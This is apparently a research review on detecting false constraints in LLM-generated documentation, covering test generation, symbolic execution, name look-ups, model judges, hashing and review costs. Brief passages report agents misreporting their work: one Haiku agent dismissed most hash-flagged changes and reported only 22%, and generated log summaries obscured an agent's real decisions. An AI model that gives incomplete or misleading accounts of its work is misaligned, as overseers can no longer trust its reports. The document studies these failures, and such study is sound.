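METAMON skips tests in which the code throws an exception, because they have no clear opposite form, so it would miss an exception that the documentation omits. In principle, it could still catch the Gamma comment, where the code returns a value. EvoSuite would only have to try a negative `a`, which would help it cover the method because that input reaches a separate line.

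### Constraints that tie several parameters together

Some constraints apply only to certain combinations of inputs, which random tests may never hit. The function `lars_path` in scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, accepts a table of data `X` and a matrix `Gram`, which can be calculated from that data. The documentation said that if `X` is `None` (missing), the caller must supply `Gram`. The code raised an error in exactly that case:

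```python
if X is None and Gram is not None:
    raise ValueError(...)
```

A caller who left out `X` and obeyed the documentation would always get an error. In the notation of the rule for safe documents, P′ did not imply P. The developers changed the sentence to "If X is None, Gram must also be None".

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Multi-parameter Constraint Errors in Python*, built a tool called MPChecker to find such errors. An earlier version of the paper, *Detecting Multi-Parameter Constraint Inconsistencies in Python Data Science Libraries* (2024), explains how it works. The tool uses symbolic execution, in which a program runs the code while keeping track of the conditions on the inputs that lead to each line. After one run, a solver called Z3 looks for input values that would make the code take a different path. The process repeats until the tool has explored as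 many paths as it can. For `lars_path`, one of the paths is

X = None and Gram ≠ None → error.

GPT-4 translates the documentation into the same notation:

if X = None, then Gram ≠ None.

Z3 then checks whether both can be true at once. They should be compatible on an ordinary path but not on one that ends in an error, where compatibility would mean that a caller could follow the documentation and still get the error. Here they are compatible on an error path, so MPChecker reports a problem. The earlier framework DRONE, by Zhou, Wang and colleagues, also used constraint solving on documented rules about parameters and exceptions.

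GPT-4 sometimes misspells a parameter or writes "<" where the documentation means ">", and a strict comparison would treat every slip as an error in the documentation. MPChecker therefore gives partial credit to near matches. It scores the similarity of "<" and "≤" as 0.82, and that of "<" and ">" as 0.5. With partial credit, it found 117 of the 126 errors in a test set, up from 87. This tolerance is risky because a real one-symbol error in the documentation can look just like a slip by GPT-4.

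Xu and colleagues call the resulting 92.8% precision, but it is recall, because it measures the share of errors the tool found (117 of 126). The test set also contained 90 correct constraints, and the paper does not clearly state how many of these the tool flagged. The researchers created most of the errors by altering 72 real constraints. The evidence from real projects is smaller but easier to interpret. The researchers reported 14 new inconsistencies, and developers confirmed 11 of them.

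GPT-4 found only 7 of the 126 errors when given just the documentation and the code, and 52 when the constraints had already been extracted. These numbers probably understate its ability, because it often reached the right verdict but explained it poorly. The solver's results don't need a prose explanation, since the path through the code serves as one.

Symbolic execution covers combinations that nobody thought to test, but it has trouble with long chains of calls. Each additional function multiplies the number of paths, so MPChecker usually replaces calls to other functions with unknown values. Two of the three unconfirmed reports were wrong for a related reason: the code checked the constraint in another file. An ordinary test runs the called functions automatically, so running the method is simpler for `startsWithAny`, where the comparison is several calls deep.

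### Invented preconditions can pass every test

Generated tests, like soundness checks on formal contracts, can miss an invented precondition. If a test generator interprets "the list must be sorted" as a requirement on the caller, it will test `findMax` only on sorted lists, and every test will pass. If it instead tests whether the function rejects unsorted lists, that test will fail, but only because the generator inferred a guarantee that the sentence doesn't state.

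A better test breaks the supposed precondition and checks whether the function still returns the correct result. If `findMax` returns the largest number from each of thousands of unsorted lists, it probably doesn't need sorted input. This also works for some of the more dangerous requirements. A team can run the nightly report job on a copy of the database with permission only to read orders. If the report is complete, the job doesn't need administrator rights, at least for the cases in that run.

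Running a command on a copy can also test claims about whether an operator can undo or repeat it. Deleting the column of phone numbers and adding it again takes a minute and shows that the numbers are gone. Kang and colleagues suggest extending document testing to installation instructions, but they tested only comments on Java methods.

### Where tests cannot settle the matter

A successful run without the precondition shows what the current code does, but not what its developers intend. The developer of `findMax` may want callers to sort their lists so that a faster version can rely on the order later. In the compression example, a test could show that a fifth method works, but not whether the developers mean to support it. When a test does fail, as in Bogus, it shows that the code and the documentation disagree, but someone still has to decide which to change or find the answer in an authoritative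 document.

The function `withdraw` is not thread-safe, but it fails only when two requests overlap at the wrong moment. If this happens once in 10,000 attempts, a test that makes 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of missing the failure (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). Pausing the program between reading the balance and writing it improves the odds, but someone must first suspect that the fault is there. Even a long run of correct withdrawals can't prove that the function is "safe for concurrent use", though one overlapping withdrawal that pays out twice disproves it.

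A performance guarantee such as "replies within two seconds" may be true on a developer's computer with 100 records and false on a busy server with ten million. A test under realistic load can refute the guarantee for the hardware, data and traffic tested. A passing result no longer applies when any of these changes, so it supports a statement such as "replied within two seconds in 99% of requests during the March load test" better than an unconditional promise.

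Tests usually replace an outside service such as a payment provider with a stand-in, which avoids charging real cards. The stand-in behaves as its author believes the provider behaves. If a model writes "safe to retry" in the docstring and then writes a stand-in that ignores repeated charges, the test will pass even if the real provider charges the customer for every retry. Many providers offer a test environment that gives better evidence, but its limits may differ from those of the live service. A team needs the provider's documentation or contract to find out how many requests a minute the live service accepts, because a test that deliberately exceeds the limit could get the account blocked.

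## Can a false constraint be caught without running the code?

A team can't always run the code behind a statement. The project may not build, or the statement may be a review comment about a few changed lines. An ordinary program can instead look up every name the text mentions, which is fast but usually misses false statements about real functions. A language model can also compare the text with the code and judge whether the text is true. In principle it can catch any kind of false statement, but the number of false alarms depends heavily on how the developer words the question.

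### Looking up names

Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis*, built a checker for generated Python. It starts by parsing the code, which means converting it into a syntax tree that records which parts are imports, function calls, arguments and so on. Take these two lines:

```python
import pandas as pd
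table = pd.read_exel("data.csv")
```

The tree shows that `pd` stands for the pandas library and that the program calls a function named `read_exel`. Without running the generated program, the checker loads the real library and lists its public functions. `read_exel` isn't among them, so the checker reports an error and suggests the most similar name, `read_excel`. Another rule catches calls to `read_excel` on a file ending in `.csv`.

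Khati and colleagues tried the checker on 200 short programs GPT-5 had written for five libraries. It flagged 141 of the 161 faulty programs and none of the 39 correct ones, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 87.6%. The precision figure is uncertain because only 39 programs were correct. A checker that wrongly flagged 7% of correct code would still have a 6% chance of flagging none of them. The researchers had also chosen the faulty programs to contain the kinds of error the checker targets.

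The automatic repairs were less reliable. In one case, the checker changed `np.arrya` to `np.array`, although the task required `np.mean`. This repair could turn a program that would have crashed into one that runs and returns the wrong result.

The same method works for documentation. A program can look up each function, parameter, file and exception that a docstring mentions. This check would have caught the invented `addOption` method in the study by Kang and colleagues. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) describes a checker that takes its list of valid names from a library's official documentation. Its designers preferred this to using a second model as a judge because models tend to be too agreeable and optimistic in that role. However, the list repeats any errors in the documentation. If a model wrote the reference page and invented a function there, a call to that function would pass.

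*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* describes a larger study, in which six models solved programming tasks from three benchmarks. The researchers checked the results with Mypy and Pyright, which look for mismatched data types and missing names in Python code. They report that such tools detected 16% to 70% of all errors and 14% to 85% of library hallucinations, depending on the model and benchmark.

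Some of these detections were lucky. The researchers examined 200 hallucinations from each benchmark by hand and asked whether the tools had flagged the actual problem:

| Benchmark | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Detectable in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| ODEX | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The last column gives the researchers' estimate of the most that better tools of this type could achieve, which is 48.5% to 77% for errors that involve invented library features. False constraints in documentation are harder to catch, because most of the names in them are real.

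### Real names in a false sentence

*ETF* (Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that closely resembles the Gamma comment. A Java method named `getString` fetches a value from `resultSet`, which holds the result of a database query. Its first line declares that it may throw an `SQLException`. Granite-20B, an IBM model, wrote that the method checks whether `resultSet` is null and throws an `SQLException` if it is.

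The method contains no such check. If `resultSet` is null, Java throws a `NullPointerException`, which a caller that handles only `SQLException` won't catch. A name look-up misses the false claim that a null `resultSet` causes an `SQLException`, because both names exist and the method declares the exception.

Type checkers don't help much here either. They can confirm that the Gamma function's parameter `a` is a number, but the type doesn't show which numbers the function accepts. *An Empirical Analysis* gives a similar example of an error these tools can't catch, where a program passes a negative value to a function that requires a positive one.

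A program can check a few common kinds of constraint against the code. RustC4, a tool for the language Rust, uses a language model to extract three kinds from the documentation: ranges of whole numbers, whether a collection may be empty, and valid positions in a list. It then compares them with the checks it finds in the parsed code. Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2025) report in *DocPrism* that RustC4's precision is above 0.95. The tool could catch a false statement that a list must not be empty, but it would miss a false "safe to retry" because that fits none of the three kinds.

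### HalluJudge

A language model can check a comment without relying on a fixed list of patterns. In *HalluJudge*, Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026) used models to judge review comments that other models had written about code changes at the software company Atlassian. In their main example, a change lets a program keep working while it waits for a user's data. The generated comment warned of SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor hides database commands in an input, and told the developer to clean the input first, but the change contained no database query. The paper counts a comment as hallucinated if it makes any claim that the change does not support.

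They compared four strategies:

- **Direct:** the judge receives the definition and a scale from 0 (fully supported) to 4 (completely unsupported or contradicted), and returns a score with a short explanation.
- **Few-shot:** the prompt adds five examples, one for each score.
- **Multi-step:** the judge first traces each claim to particular lines, then looks for conflicts and missing context.
- **Tree of thoughts:** the judge argues that the comment is supported, argues that it isn't, matches each claim to lines of code and considers whether the comment strays beyond the change. Then it weighs the results.

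The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R):

| Strategy | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Few-shot | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Multi-step | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Tree of thoughts | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues' summary of HalluJudge combines figures from two different strategies, an F1 score of 0.85 and a cost of $0.009 per comment. With Gemini 3, the direct prompt cost $0.009 and the tree of thoughts cost about $0.014. Both are cheap compared with a developer's time.

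The scores come from 143 comments, of which human readers had labelled 32 as hallucinated, so a difference of 0.03 may reflect only a few comments. The scores may also overstate how well the judge detects hallucinations. For GPT-5.1 with the few-shot prompt, the reported precision (0.75) and recall (0.64) would give an F1 of 0.69, but the published value is 0.67. This suggests that each figure is an average of the scores for hallucinated and accurate comments. If the averages are weighted by the number of comments, a judge that labelled every comment accurate would get an F1 of 0.68.

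The researchers also compared the verdicts with developers' reactions to 557 comments in daily use. For the direct prompt with Gemini 3, they report a figure of 67%, which averages two percentages. Developers had given a thumbs-up to 69% of the comments that the judge accepted, and the judge had accepted 65% of the comments with a thumbs-up. But 370 of the 557 comments had a thumbs-up, so accepting comments at random would have produced about 66% instead of 69%. The published figures imply that the judge rejected about 42% of the comments that developers disliked and 35% of those they liked.

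That relationship is weak, but it is poor evidence of how well the judge recognises false claims, because a developer may dislike a comment that is true but trivial, or approve of a warning without checking it.

### Detectors trained on planted errors

In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained a hallucination detector for summaries with three sections: the steps that reproduce a bug, what the program does and what it should do. The last section is a constraint on the program, so an invented sentence there could lead a developer to change behavior that was already correct.

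The best detector, based on the small model Ministral-3B, reached an average F1 of 0.89 in deciding whether a summary contained an error. When the researchers only prompted the same model, its best score was 0.68. The detector correctly classified 95% of the added statements but only 38% of the removals.

All of these results rest on planted errors. Nirujan and colleagues had a language model add, remove or reorder information in about half of a set of existing bug reports, then trained and tested their detector on the whole set. To motivate the work, they also labeled 80 real model-generated summaries by hand and found fabricated content in about 12% of the sections, but they didn't test the detector on those labels.

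The detector may also have learned partly to recognise a language model's style, because a model wrote the altered sections while the clean ones kept the wording of the original reports. That would be useless in practice, where a model writes every summary.

An earlier detector, C4RLLaMA, was much less reliable on real documentation than on artificial pairs like those it was trained on. Its training data paired old comments with newer versions of the code, combinations that had never existed in any project. When Xu, Wahab and colleagues checked its alarms by hand, 83% were right on pairs of this kind. It also flagged all 500 Java functions they tested with their actual documentation, but only 8% of the alarms they checked in that set were right.

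### What should the judge be asked?

DocPrism is itself a judge, and its designers tested several ways of putting the question to the same model, Llama 3.1 70B. They used 52 Python functions with documentation written by developers. Only about seven contained a real error, so the figures are rough:

| Design | Functions flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report any inconsistency | 94% | 0.12 | 1.00 |
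| Also quote the conflicting text and code | 94% | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Also ignore details that the documentation omits | 98% | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Label each problem by type; a program deletes omissions | 48% | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Answer a separate yes-or-no question for each type; a program deletes omissions | 14% | 0.71 | 0.71 |

With the simplest prompt, 72% of the complaints were about code details that the documentation left out. Telling the model to ignore these omissions didn't solve the problem. Having it list them in a separate part of the answer, and then deleting that part, worked much better. On 1,991 functions from 20 projects, the final design flagged 17%, and 63% of the flagged functions had a real error. However, the filter also deletes complaints about missing preconditions, and a missing precondition can be as dangerous as an invented guarantee.

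OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which is newer than Llama 3.1, also flagged more than 80% of the functions when the prompt asked for quotations and told it to ignore omissions. Maharaj and colleagues also got poor results when they asked GPT-4o directly which parts of a code summary were wrong. Its average F1 was 0.28, close to the 0.24 it would have got by flagging every summary. The score rose to 0.73 with their own method, which first looks up the names in the summary and then has the model judge the description of each one separately.

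Quoting the code doubled the share of individual complaints that were right, from 7% to 14%, but didn't reduce the number of flagged functions. It also lets a developer check the complaint faster and lets a program confirm that the quoted line exists, though not that the line proves the point.

Detection also depends on what the judge must quote. DocPrism asks for code that *conflicts* with the documentation. No line conflicts with the invented precondition that `findMax` needs a sorted list, because the code works on any list. A judge that had to quote a line *supporting* each statement would find none and raise an alarm. It would also raise a false alarm for the developer's rule about four compression methods, which was real but had no trace in the code. HalluJudge likewise requires the code to support the comment. Its multi-step and tree-of-thoughts prompts both ask for supporting lines,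 but the first did slightly worse than the direct prompt and the second slightly better.

A third verdict, "unresolved", would separate statements that the code contradicts from those it neither confirms nor contradicts. The SQL warning belongs in the second group. Nothing in the change supports it, but the function that fetches the user's data might build an unsafe query in another file. In DocPrism, 35% of the false complaints arose because the judge wasn't given a function that the code called. One function's docstring described it as printing "the bug information". The function got this information from `info()`, and the judge complained because it didn't have the code of `info()`. "Unresolved" would have been the correct verdict, and could have triggered a fetch of the missing code.

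People need the third verdict too, since the readers in the study by Liu and colleagues couldn't settle many of the review comments. The checking agent that Wang and colleagues used on false claims in agents' reasoning had three verdicts. None of these studies compared the same judge with and without the third verdict, so its benefit is plausible but unmeasured. Usman's experiments with forms suggest that the benefit will vary from model to model.

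A third verdict also wouldn't stop a judge from misreading the documentation. Some of DocPrism's false alarms arose because the judge mistook requirements on the caller for features the function should implement. A programmer who expects `sendBatch` to reject long lists makes the same mistake.

### Confidence and repeated answers

A model's uncertainty is another possible warning sign. When a model generates text, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. If the words it chose had low probabilities, it may have been guessing. A developer can also ask for the same docstring several times and compare the results.

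Liu and colleagues tested the first idea on generated review comments and commit messages, using several measures of confidence. They also measured how strongly the changed code had influenced the text, and how similar the text was to the code or to a human reference. The best single measure had a ROC-AUC of only 0.57 for review comments and 0.62 for commit messages, where 0.5 is chance. Combining measures raised these to 0.69 and 0.75, but Liu and colleagues chose and fitted the combination on the labelled texts, so it may do worse on new ones. They also left out the texts that the readers couldn't judge, which are probably the hardest.

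Some errors received high confidence scores. For example, one generated comment was an instruction to pass the setting `tlsClientConfig` to a function that was already receiving it. The model used to measure confidence scored how well each word fitted the context, and it gave this name a high score, apparently because the name appeared in the code.

Repeated sampling should work best for arbitrary facts. A model that doesn't know a service's request limit may answer 100, 60 and 1,000 on three attempts. A false statement that follows a familiar pattern is harder to catch. A false claim that a method throws an exception for bad input may well be of this kind. If a particular falsehood appears in each sample with probability q, independently of the others, five samples will all contain it with probability q⁵. For q = 0.3, that is 0.2%, so the samples nearly always disagree. For q = 0.95, it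 is 77%, and the agreement looks like confirmation.

Research on generated code supports this concern. *SPLASH* (2026) finds that when programs pass all their functional tests but fail a security test, models tend to make the errors with high confidence and repeat them across samples. Asking the model how sure it is may be even less useful. *Functional Entropy* (2026) cites work by Spiess and colleagues in which confidence scores based on word probabilities matched the actual error rates of generated code better than the confidence that models expressed in words. Rewording the question is an easy way to test whether a judge's answers are stable, and GPT-4.1 mini failed this test in the CASCADE study.

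### When the writer and the judge are similar

A second model adds little as a checker if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first model writes 20 false statements, and the second normally catches 70% of false statements. If the second model's misses are unrelated to the first's mistakes, about 6 false statements remain. But if 10 of the 20 come from a misconception that both models share, the second misses all of those and about 3 of the others, leaving about 13.

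Maharaj and colleagues describe a Java method named `int16` that adds a column of 16-bit numbers to a table. Llama 3 70B wrote that the column has the data type `int16`, which exists in some languages, such as Go, but not in Java. Several models, including ones from the Llama and Granite families, missed the mistake when asked to check the text. Models acting as judges also tended to accept false descriptions of functions whose code they couldn't see, apparently because they guessed from the name, as the model that wrote the description had.

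Combining different prompts for the same judge doesn't seem to help. When Tantithamthavorn and colleagues averaged the scores from their four prompting strategies, Gemini 3 reached an F1 of 0.81, below the 0.85 of its best single strategy.

It is less clear that a judge from another company would do better. In *An Empirical Analysis*, OpenAI's o3-mini judged whether generated programs would run. If models from one company shared many blind spots, o3-mini should have missed more errors by GPT-4, also from OpenAI, than by Anthropic's Claude 3. It didn't:

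| Benchmark | Claude 3's errors found | GPT-4's errors found |
|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 43% | 43% |
| ODEX | 9% | 32% |
| BigCodeBench | 12% | 11% |

The comparison is indirect, because the two writers made different errors and the task was to judge code rather than documentation. The HalluJudge results don't settle the question either. Gemini 3 was a better judge than GPT-5.1, and GPT-5 was one of the three models that wrote the comments, but the scores combine all three writers, and Gemini 3 may be a better judge in general.

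Name look-ups don't have this weakness, because a list of real functions or data types doesn't depend on a model's output. In the `int16` case, checking the name against a list of Java's data types would have caught the error that several models failed to detect.

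## How should a team publish and maintain generated documentation?

Name look-ups, tests and language-model judges all miss some false constraints, so a team also needs rules for what it publishes and when it rechecks the text. Experiments support some of these rules, and others are inferred from how false constraints arise and do harm.

### A source for every constraint

The team should instruct the generator to cite the line of code, test or dated document that supports each constraint, and to leave the constraint out if it finds none. The instruction alone isn't enough, because several models in Usman's experiments filled in fields they were free to leave open. A program can then delete any constraint that still has no source.

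Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Issue Retrieval and Verification Enhanced Supplementary Code Comment Generation*, tested a version of this rule on ten Apache projects. Their tool, IsComment, has a model write comments for a Java method from an issue report, which is an online discussion of a bug or request. Such reports often contain facts that the code doesn't show. For example, one developer's comment warns that a setting "will only work if headersInline is set to true", which nobody could learn from the method's single line of code. A program then deletes every generated sentence that seems unrelated to the method or resembles no sentence in the report.

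About 70% of the generated sentences passed the filter. With GPT-4o, those sentences covered 84% of the developers' own comments, compared with 88% before the filter and 36% when the model was given only the code. Because the filter measures similarity rather than truth, it would probably accept "at least 1,000 items" where the report has "at most". It also rejected 13% of the developers' own sentences, although three developers had confirmed that the reports supported those comments.

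A stricter check is possible for code in a formal language. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes DocAuth, a tool that turns formal properties of a function into English sentences, then translates each sentence back and checks the result. Of six methods, DocAuth produced the highest share of sentences attributable to the function. Its advantage over a method that used any proved property came mainly from rechecking the finished sentences, which suggests that a true property can be translated into a bad sentence.

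For ordinary code, a program can confirm that a cited line exists and that a cited test passes, but someone still has to judge whether the line supports the sentence that cites it.

### Which evidence would settle a claim?

A team can't check every claim equally well, so it should first sort claims by how much harm each would do if it were false. One way is to ask what a reader who believed the claim would do differently. Someone who reads that a file name is "already validated" may drop a security check, and someone who reads that a job needs administrator rights will grant them. A false claim that a list of colours is in alphabetical order may only make a menu look untidy. This advice is based on reasoning.

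The right evidence depends on the type of claim:

| Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Precondition | A test that breaks it and checks whether the result is still right, plus the designer's answer on whether later versions may rely on it |
| Exception ("throws E if C") | A test that makes C true and expects exactly E |
| Numeric limit ("rejects more than n") | A test with n, which must succeed, and one with n + 1, which must fail |
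| Thread safety | The designer's explanation of which lock or other mechanism protects the data; overlapping test runs can refute the claim but not prove it |
| Access requirement | A run of every task on a copy of the system without the right in question, plus the platform's list of permissions |
| Quota of an outside service | The provider's documentation or contract for the team's own plan, with its date |
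| Reversibility | The change and its reversal on a copy, with a comparison of the data before and after |

A test of a 1,000-item limit should check that 1,000 items pass and 1,001 fail. If both pass, the code doesn't enforce the limit. If both fail, the real limit may be lower, or the test may be failing for another reason, so it should also check the error message. A test with 5,000 items wouldn't distinguish "at most 1,000" from "fewer than 1,000".

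### Documentation that runs with every build

Some claims can become part of the build, the automatic process that compiles and tests the software after a change. A docstring can contain its own tests:

```python
# Illustration
def sendBatch(items):
    """Send the items in one request and return their number.

    >>> sendBatch(["x"] * 1000)
    1000
    >>> sendBatch(["x"] * 1001)
    Traceback (most recent call last):
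        ...
    ValueError: at most 1000 items
    """
```

Python's built-in *doctest* tool finds such examples, runs them and reports any whose output differs from the documented output. If `sendBatch` has no limit, the second example returns 1001 and the check fails. The example also shows that the function itself rejects long lists, which the phrase "at most 1,000 items" does not specify. The tool can also check text files, and in the manual's demonstration it finds a tutorial that gives the factorial of 6 as 120 when the function returns 720.

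The argument for doctests, which are automatically tested code examples in documentation, is based on how they work rather than on a measured drop in errors. *OxyMake* (2026) describes a workflow program with 63 doctests. The build fails if one of them no longer compiles, but no program checks the prose in the project's 109 documentation files. A false claim such as "safe for concurrent use" could therefore appear next to an example that passes.

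A team should also be careful with examples that a model makes by running the code and copying the output. They will always pass, even if the code has a bug, in which case the documentation will present the bug as a rule.

### Questions for people and labels for readers

Claims that tests can't settle should go to someone with authority over the design. For the compression method, that is the maintainer who decides which formats to support. For a quota, it may be whoever manages the contract with the provider. A specific question such as "May callers rely on `sendBatch` to reject more than 1,000 items?" is easier to answer than a request to approve a whole page. The team can cite the dated answer as the claim's source.

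Someone other than the person who prompted the model should also check the result. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a project under nuclear quality rules, which require someone other than the originator to verify the work. The project treats the person directing the agent as the originator. This requirement comes from industry regulation, not an experiment. The project also found that generated summaries of the agent's logs shortened or obscured its real decisions, so a reviewer needs the original evidence, not just the model's account. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to reviewers when a contribution arrives without its reasons, checks or a responsible person.

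If a team publishes a claim before checking it, it should mark the claim as unverified. The evidence that labels change readers' behaviour is mixed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites a small eye-tracking experiment by Tang and colleagues in which developers who knew a model had written some code checked it more and repaired it better. In a larger experiment summarised in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision, and the label "human" or "AI" had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. Both experiments concerned code, so neither shows how readers treat a labelled sentence in a manual.

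Open-source projects already use labels to guide review. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) quotes the project Spec Kit, which wants contributors to disclose AI assistance so that reviewers know "how much scrutiny to apply". Disclosure is extra work for contributors, and some may fear unequal treatment. According to *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), projects often recommend a line such as "Assisted-by" in the commit message, but it is unclear how often contributors comply.

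Such a line doesn't help someone who reads only the published manual, and it doesn't separate checked claims from unchecked ones. A note beside the sentence, such as "unverified: no source found for this limit", does both. A label is too weak a safeguard for claims that could do serious harm, so the team should leave them out until someone confirms them.

### When the source changes

Documentation that was correct when someone checked it can become false when the code changes. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn found that 63.2% of the agents' pull requests that changed code changed no documentation file. This is not an error rate, because many changes need no new documentation and the method doesn't count edits to docstrings. But the pattern tended to continue. Within 90 days, 24% of the code files changed without documentation were part of a later pull request that updated documentation, compared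 with 48% of the files changed with documentation.

The easiest check is to search for names in the documentation that no longer appear in the code. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, did this for the instruction files of 356 projects, using a standard command that a team can run with every build. In 82 projects (23%), they found at least one name that was in the code when the instruction file first appeared but had since disappeared. One of the two researchers inspected 50 of the flagged names and judged 32 to be clearly correct detections. The check misses changes in behavior. *DocSync* (2026) gives the example of a parameter whose valid range shrinks while the function's name and parameters stay the same.

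*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes a detector for outdated documentation that tracks changes by whole file. One developer used Claude Code to build a multiplayer simulation of 108,000 lines. The agents could consult 34 documents about its parts, and an index linked each part to its source files. At the start of a session, the detector reads the recent commits and warns the agent if someone has changed the source files but not the matching document.

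Outdated documents misled the agents at least twice. In one case, a document on combat still described data fields that the project had replaced, so an agent calculated damage through obsolete code. The result looked correct, and only testing exposed the error. Vasilopoulos gives no accuracy figures for the detector.

A more precise method uses a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a piece of text. Practically any edit to the text changes its hash. A team can store the hash of the lines that support a claim:

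```yaml
# Illustration
claim: "sendBatch rejects lists of more than 1,000 items"
source: send.py, lines 40-43
source_hash: 7c1e09b4
checked: 2026-12-01
owner: messaging team
```

When the lines change, the hash no longer matches and the claim loses its verified status. Jarmak uses hashes this way for a project map and for snapshots that a program regenerates whenever the files they cover change. These are examples from practice, with no measured benefit. Jarmak also describes a file for agents that had no such check and contained 35 rules while its header still gave the number as 29.

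Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026), in *EA-Graph*, tested hashes for individual claims in seven generated projects, each with 96 behaviors supposedly verified against a reference program. The researchers then changed parts of the reference, such as a single value in a table, and asked agents which behaviors they could no longer vouch for. The changes affected about 17 behaviors per project, but checking whole files would have flagged about 88.

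Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a median F1 of 1.00 with hashes and 0.27 with ordinary notes. The more capable Sonnet 5 scored 0.97 even with ordinary notes, so the benefit was clear only for the smaller model. The agents couldn't see earlier versions of the reference, but in an early trial where they could, most compared the versions, and hashes gave no advantage. A team with a complete version history may therefore need hashes mainly as an automatic trigger for a new check.

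In one Haiku session, the hashes identified every affected behavior, but the agent gave reasons to dismiss most of them and reported only 22%. It is safer for a program to withdraw the verified status without using a model to decide.

Hashes work only if they cover everything the claim depends on. For example, the hash of `startsWithAny` would stay the same if someone changed the deeper function that does the comparison, although a test could detect the change. For an outside service whose code the team can't see, the best option is to set a date for rechecking the provider's documentation. Hsu and colleagues put claims in a separate category, "unprovable", when the source has changed but the new version isn't available, and a team could do the same.

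Correcting a false claim is usually better than deleting it, because some agents in the study by Mehtiyev and colleagues guessed the outdated folder even without the false line.

### Is the checking worth its cost?

Suppose a model documents 400 functions with six claims each, and 2.5% of these 2,400 claims, or 60, are false. A detector finds 60% of the false claims, which is 36. Its precision is 30%, so it raises 120 alarms, 84 of which flag true claims. A person needs ten minutes to check an alarm and five to compare any other claim with the code. All these numbers are assumptions for illustration.

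| Policy | Review hours | False claims left | True claims lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Delete every flagged claim | 0 | 24 | 84 |
| Check every flagged claim | 20 | 24 | 0 |
| Read every claim without a detector | 200 | 31 | 608 |
| Write two claims per function and check the flagged ones | 7 | 8 | 1,560 never written |

The row for reading every claim uses the success rates from the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, which may differ when errors are rare. It also assumes that the team deletes whatever the reader rejects. The rows for checking flagged claims assume that the reviewer is always right. If reviewers recognised only half of the false claims among those flagged, about 42 false claims would remain instead of 24. A failing test or a quoted line should make flagged claims easier to judge.

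The assumed detector is also better than some real ones. If CASCADE's rates applied to single claims, a team would spend about 17 hours checking alarms and find only 13 of the 60 false claims.

When a better model makes fewer false claims, reviewers need more time to find each one. If 0.5% of the claims were false and the detector were unchanged, the review would take more than two hours per error found, compared with 33 minutes in the original example.

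For minor claims, this process may well take more work than the documentation is worth. In that case, the team can delete flagged claims without reviewing them. In the example, this removes 36 false claims and loses fewer than 4% of the true ones.

Claims that could do serious harm need a different calculation. Suppose 120 of the 2,400 claims could do such harm, their error rate is the same, and the detector flags 6 of them. About one false claim remains among the other 114. If it takes half an hour to check each one properly, the team spends 57 hours to find roughly one error. That is reasonable if the error could expose a customer database, but not if it could only delay a weekly report. The real error rate for high-harm claims could be higher, since they are often about things the code doesn't show.

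In practice, maintenance can take less work than these figures suggest. Vasilopoulos maintained about 26,000 lines of instructions and documents in one to two hours a week, mostly by having the agent update them in the same session as the code. This estimate comes from one developer on one project and may not apply to a team that has to agree on each change.

Generating less text is the simplest way to reduce the cost. The generated instruction files that Gloaguen and colleagues tested raised costs without measurably improving success. Khatri examined failed tasks and found that the agents lacked the skill to implement the change rather than knowledge about the project. Jarmak therefore recommends comparing any instruction file with having no file at all, and giving each instruction an owner, a reason, an event that triggers a review and a condition for deleting it. Without such conditions,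 files tend to grow. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, studied 2,303 instruction files and found that developers mostly made small additions and seldom deleted anything.

A team can start by cutting statements that a reader could get from the code in a few seconds. The more useful statements explain decisions that the code doesn't show. In the project that Vasilopoulos describes, one document explained which data the program should save permanently and which only until the next level. Agents used it in 74 sessions over four weeks without causing any bugs in the save system. However, the project didn't compare these sessions with similar work done without the document.

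A model can't reliably derive such decisions from code, so the statements most worth publishing are often the hardest to source. Issue reports, design notes and contracts may record these decisions, and a model can usefully collect them if it cites the source for each one.
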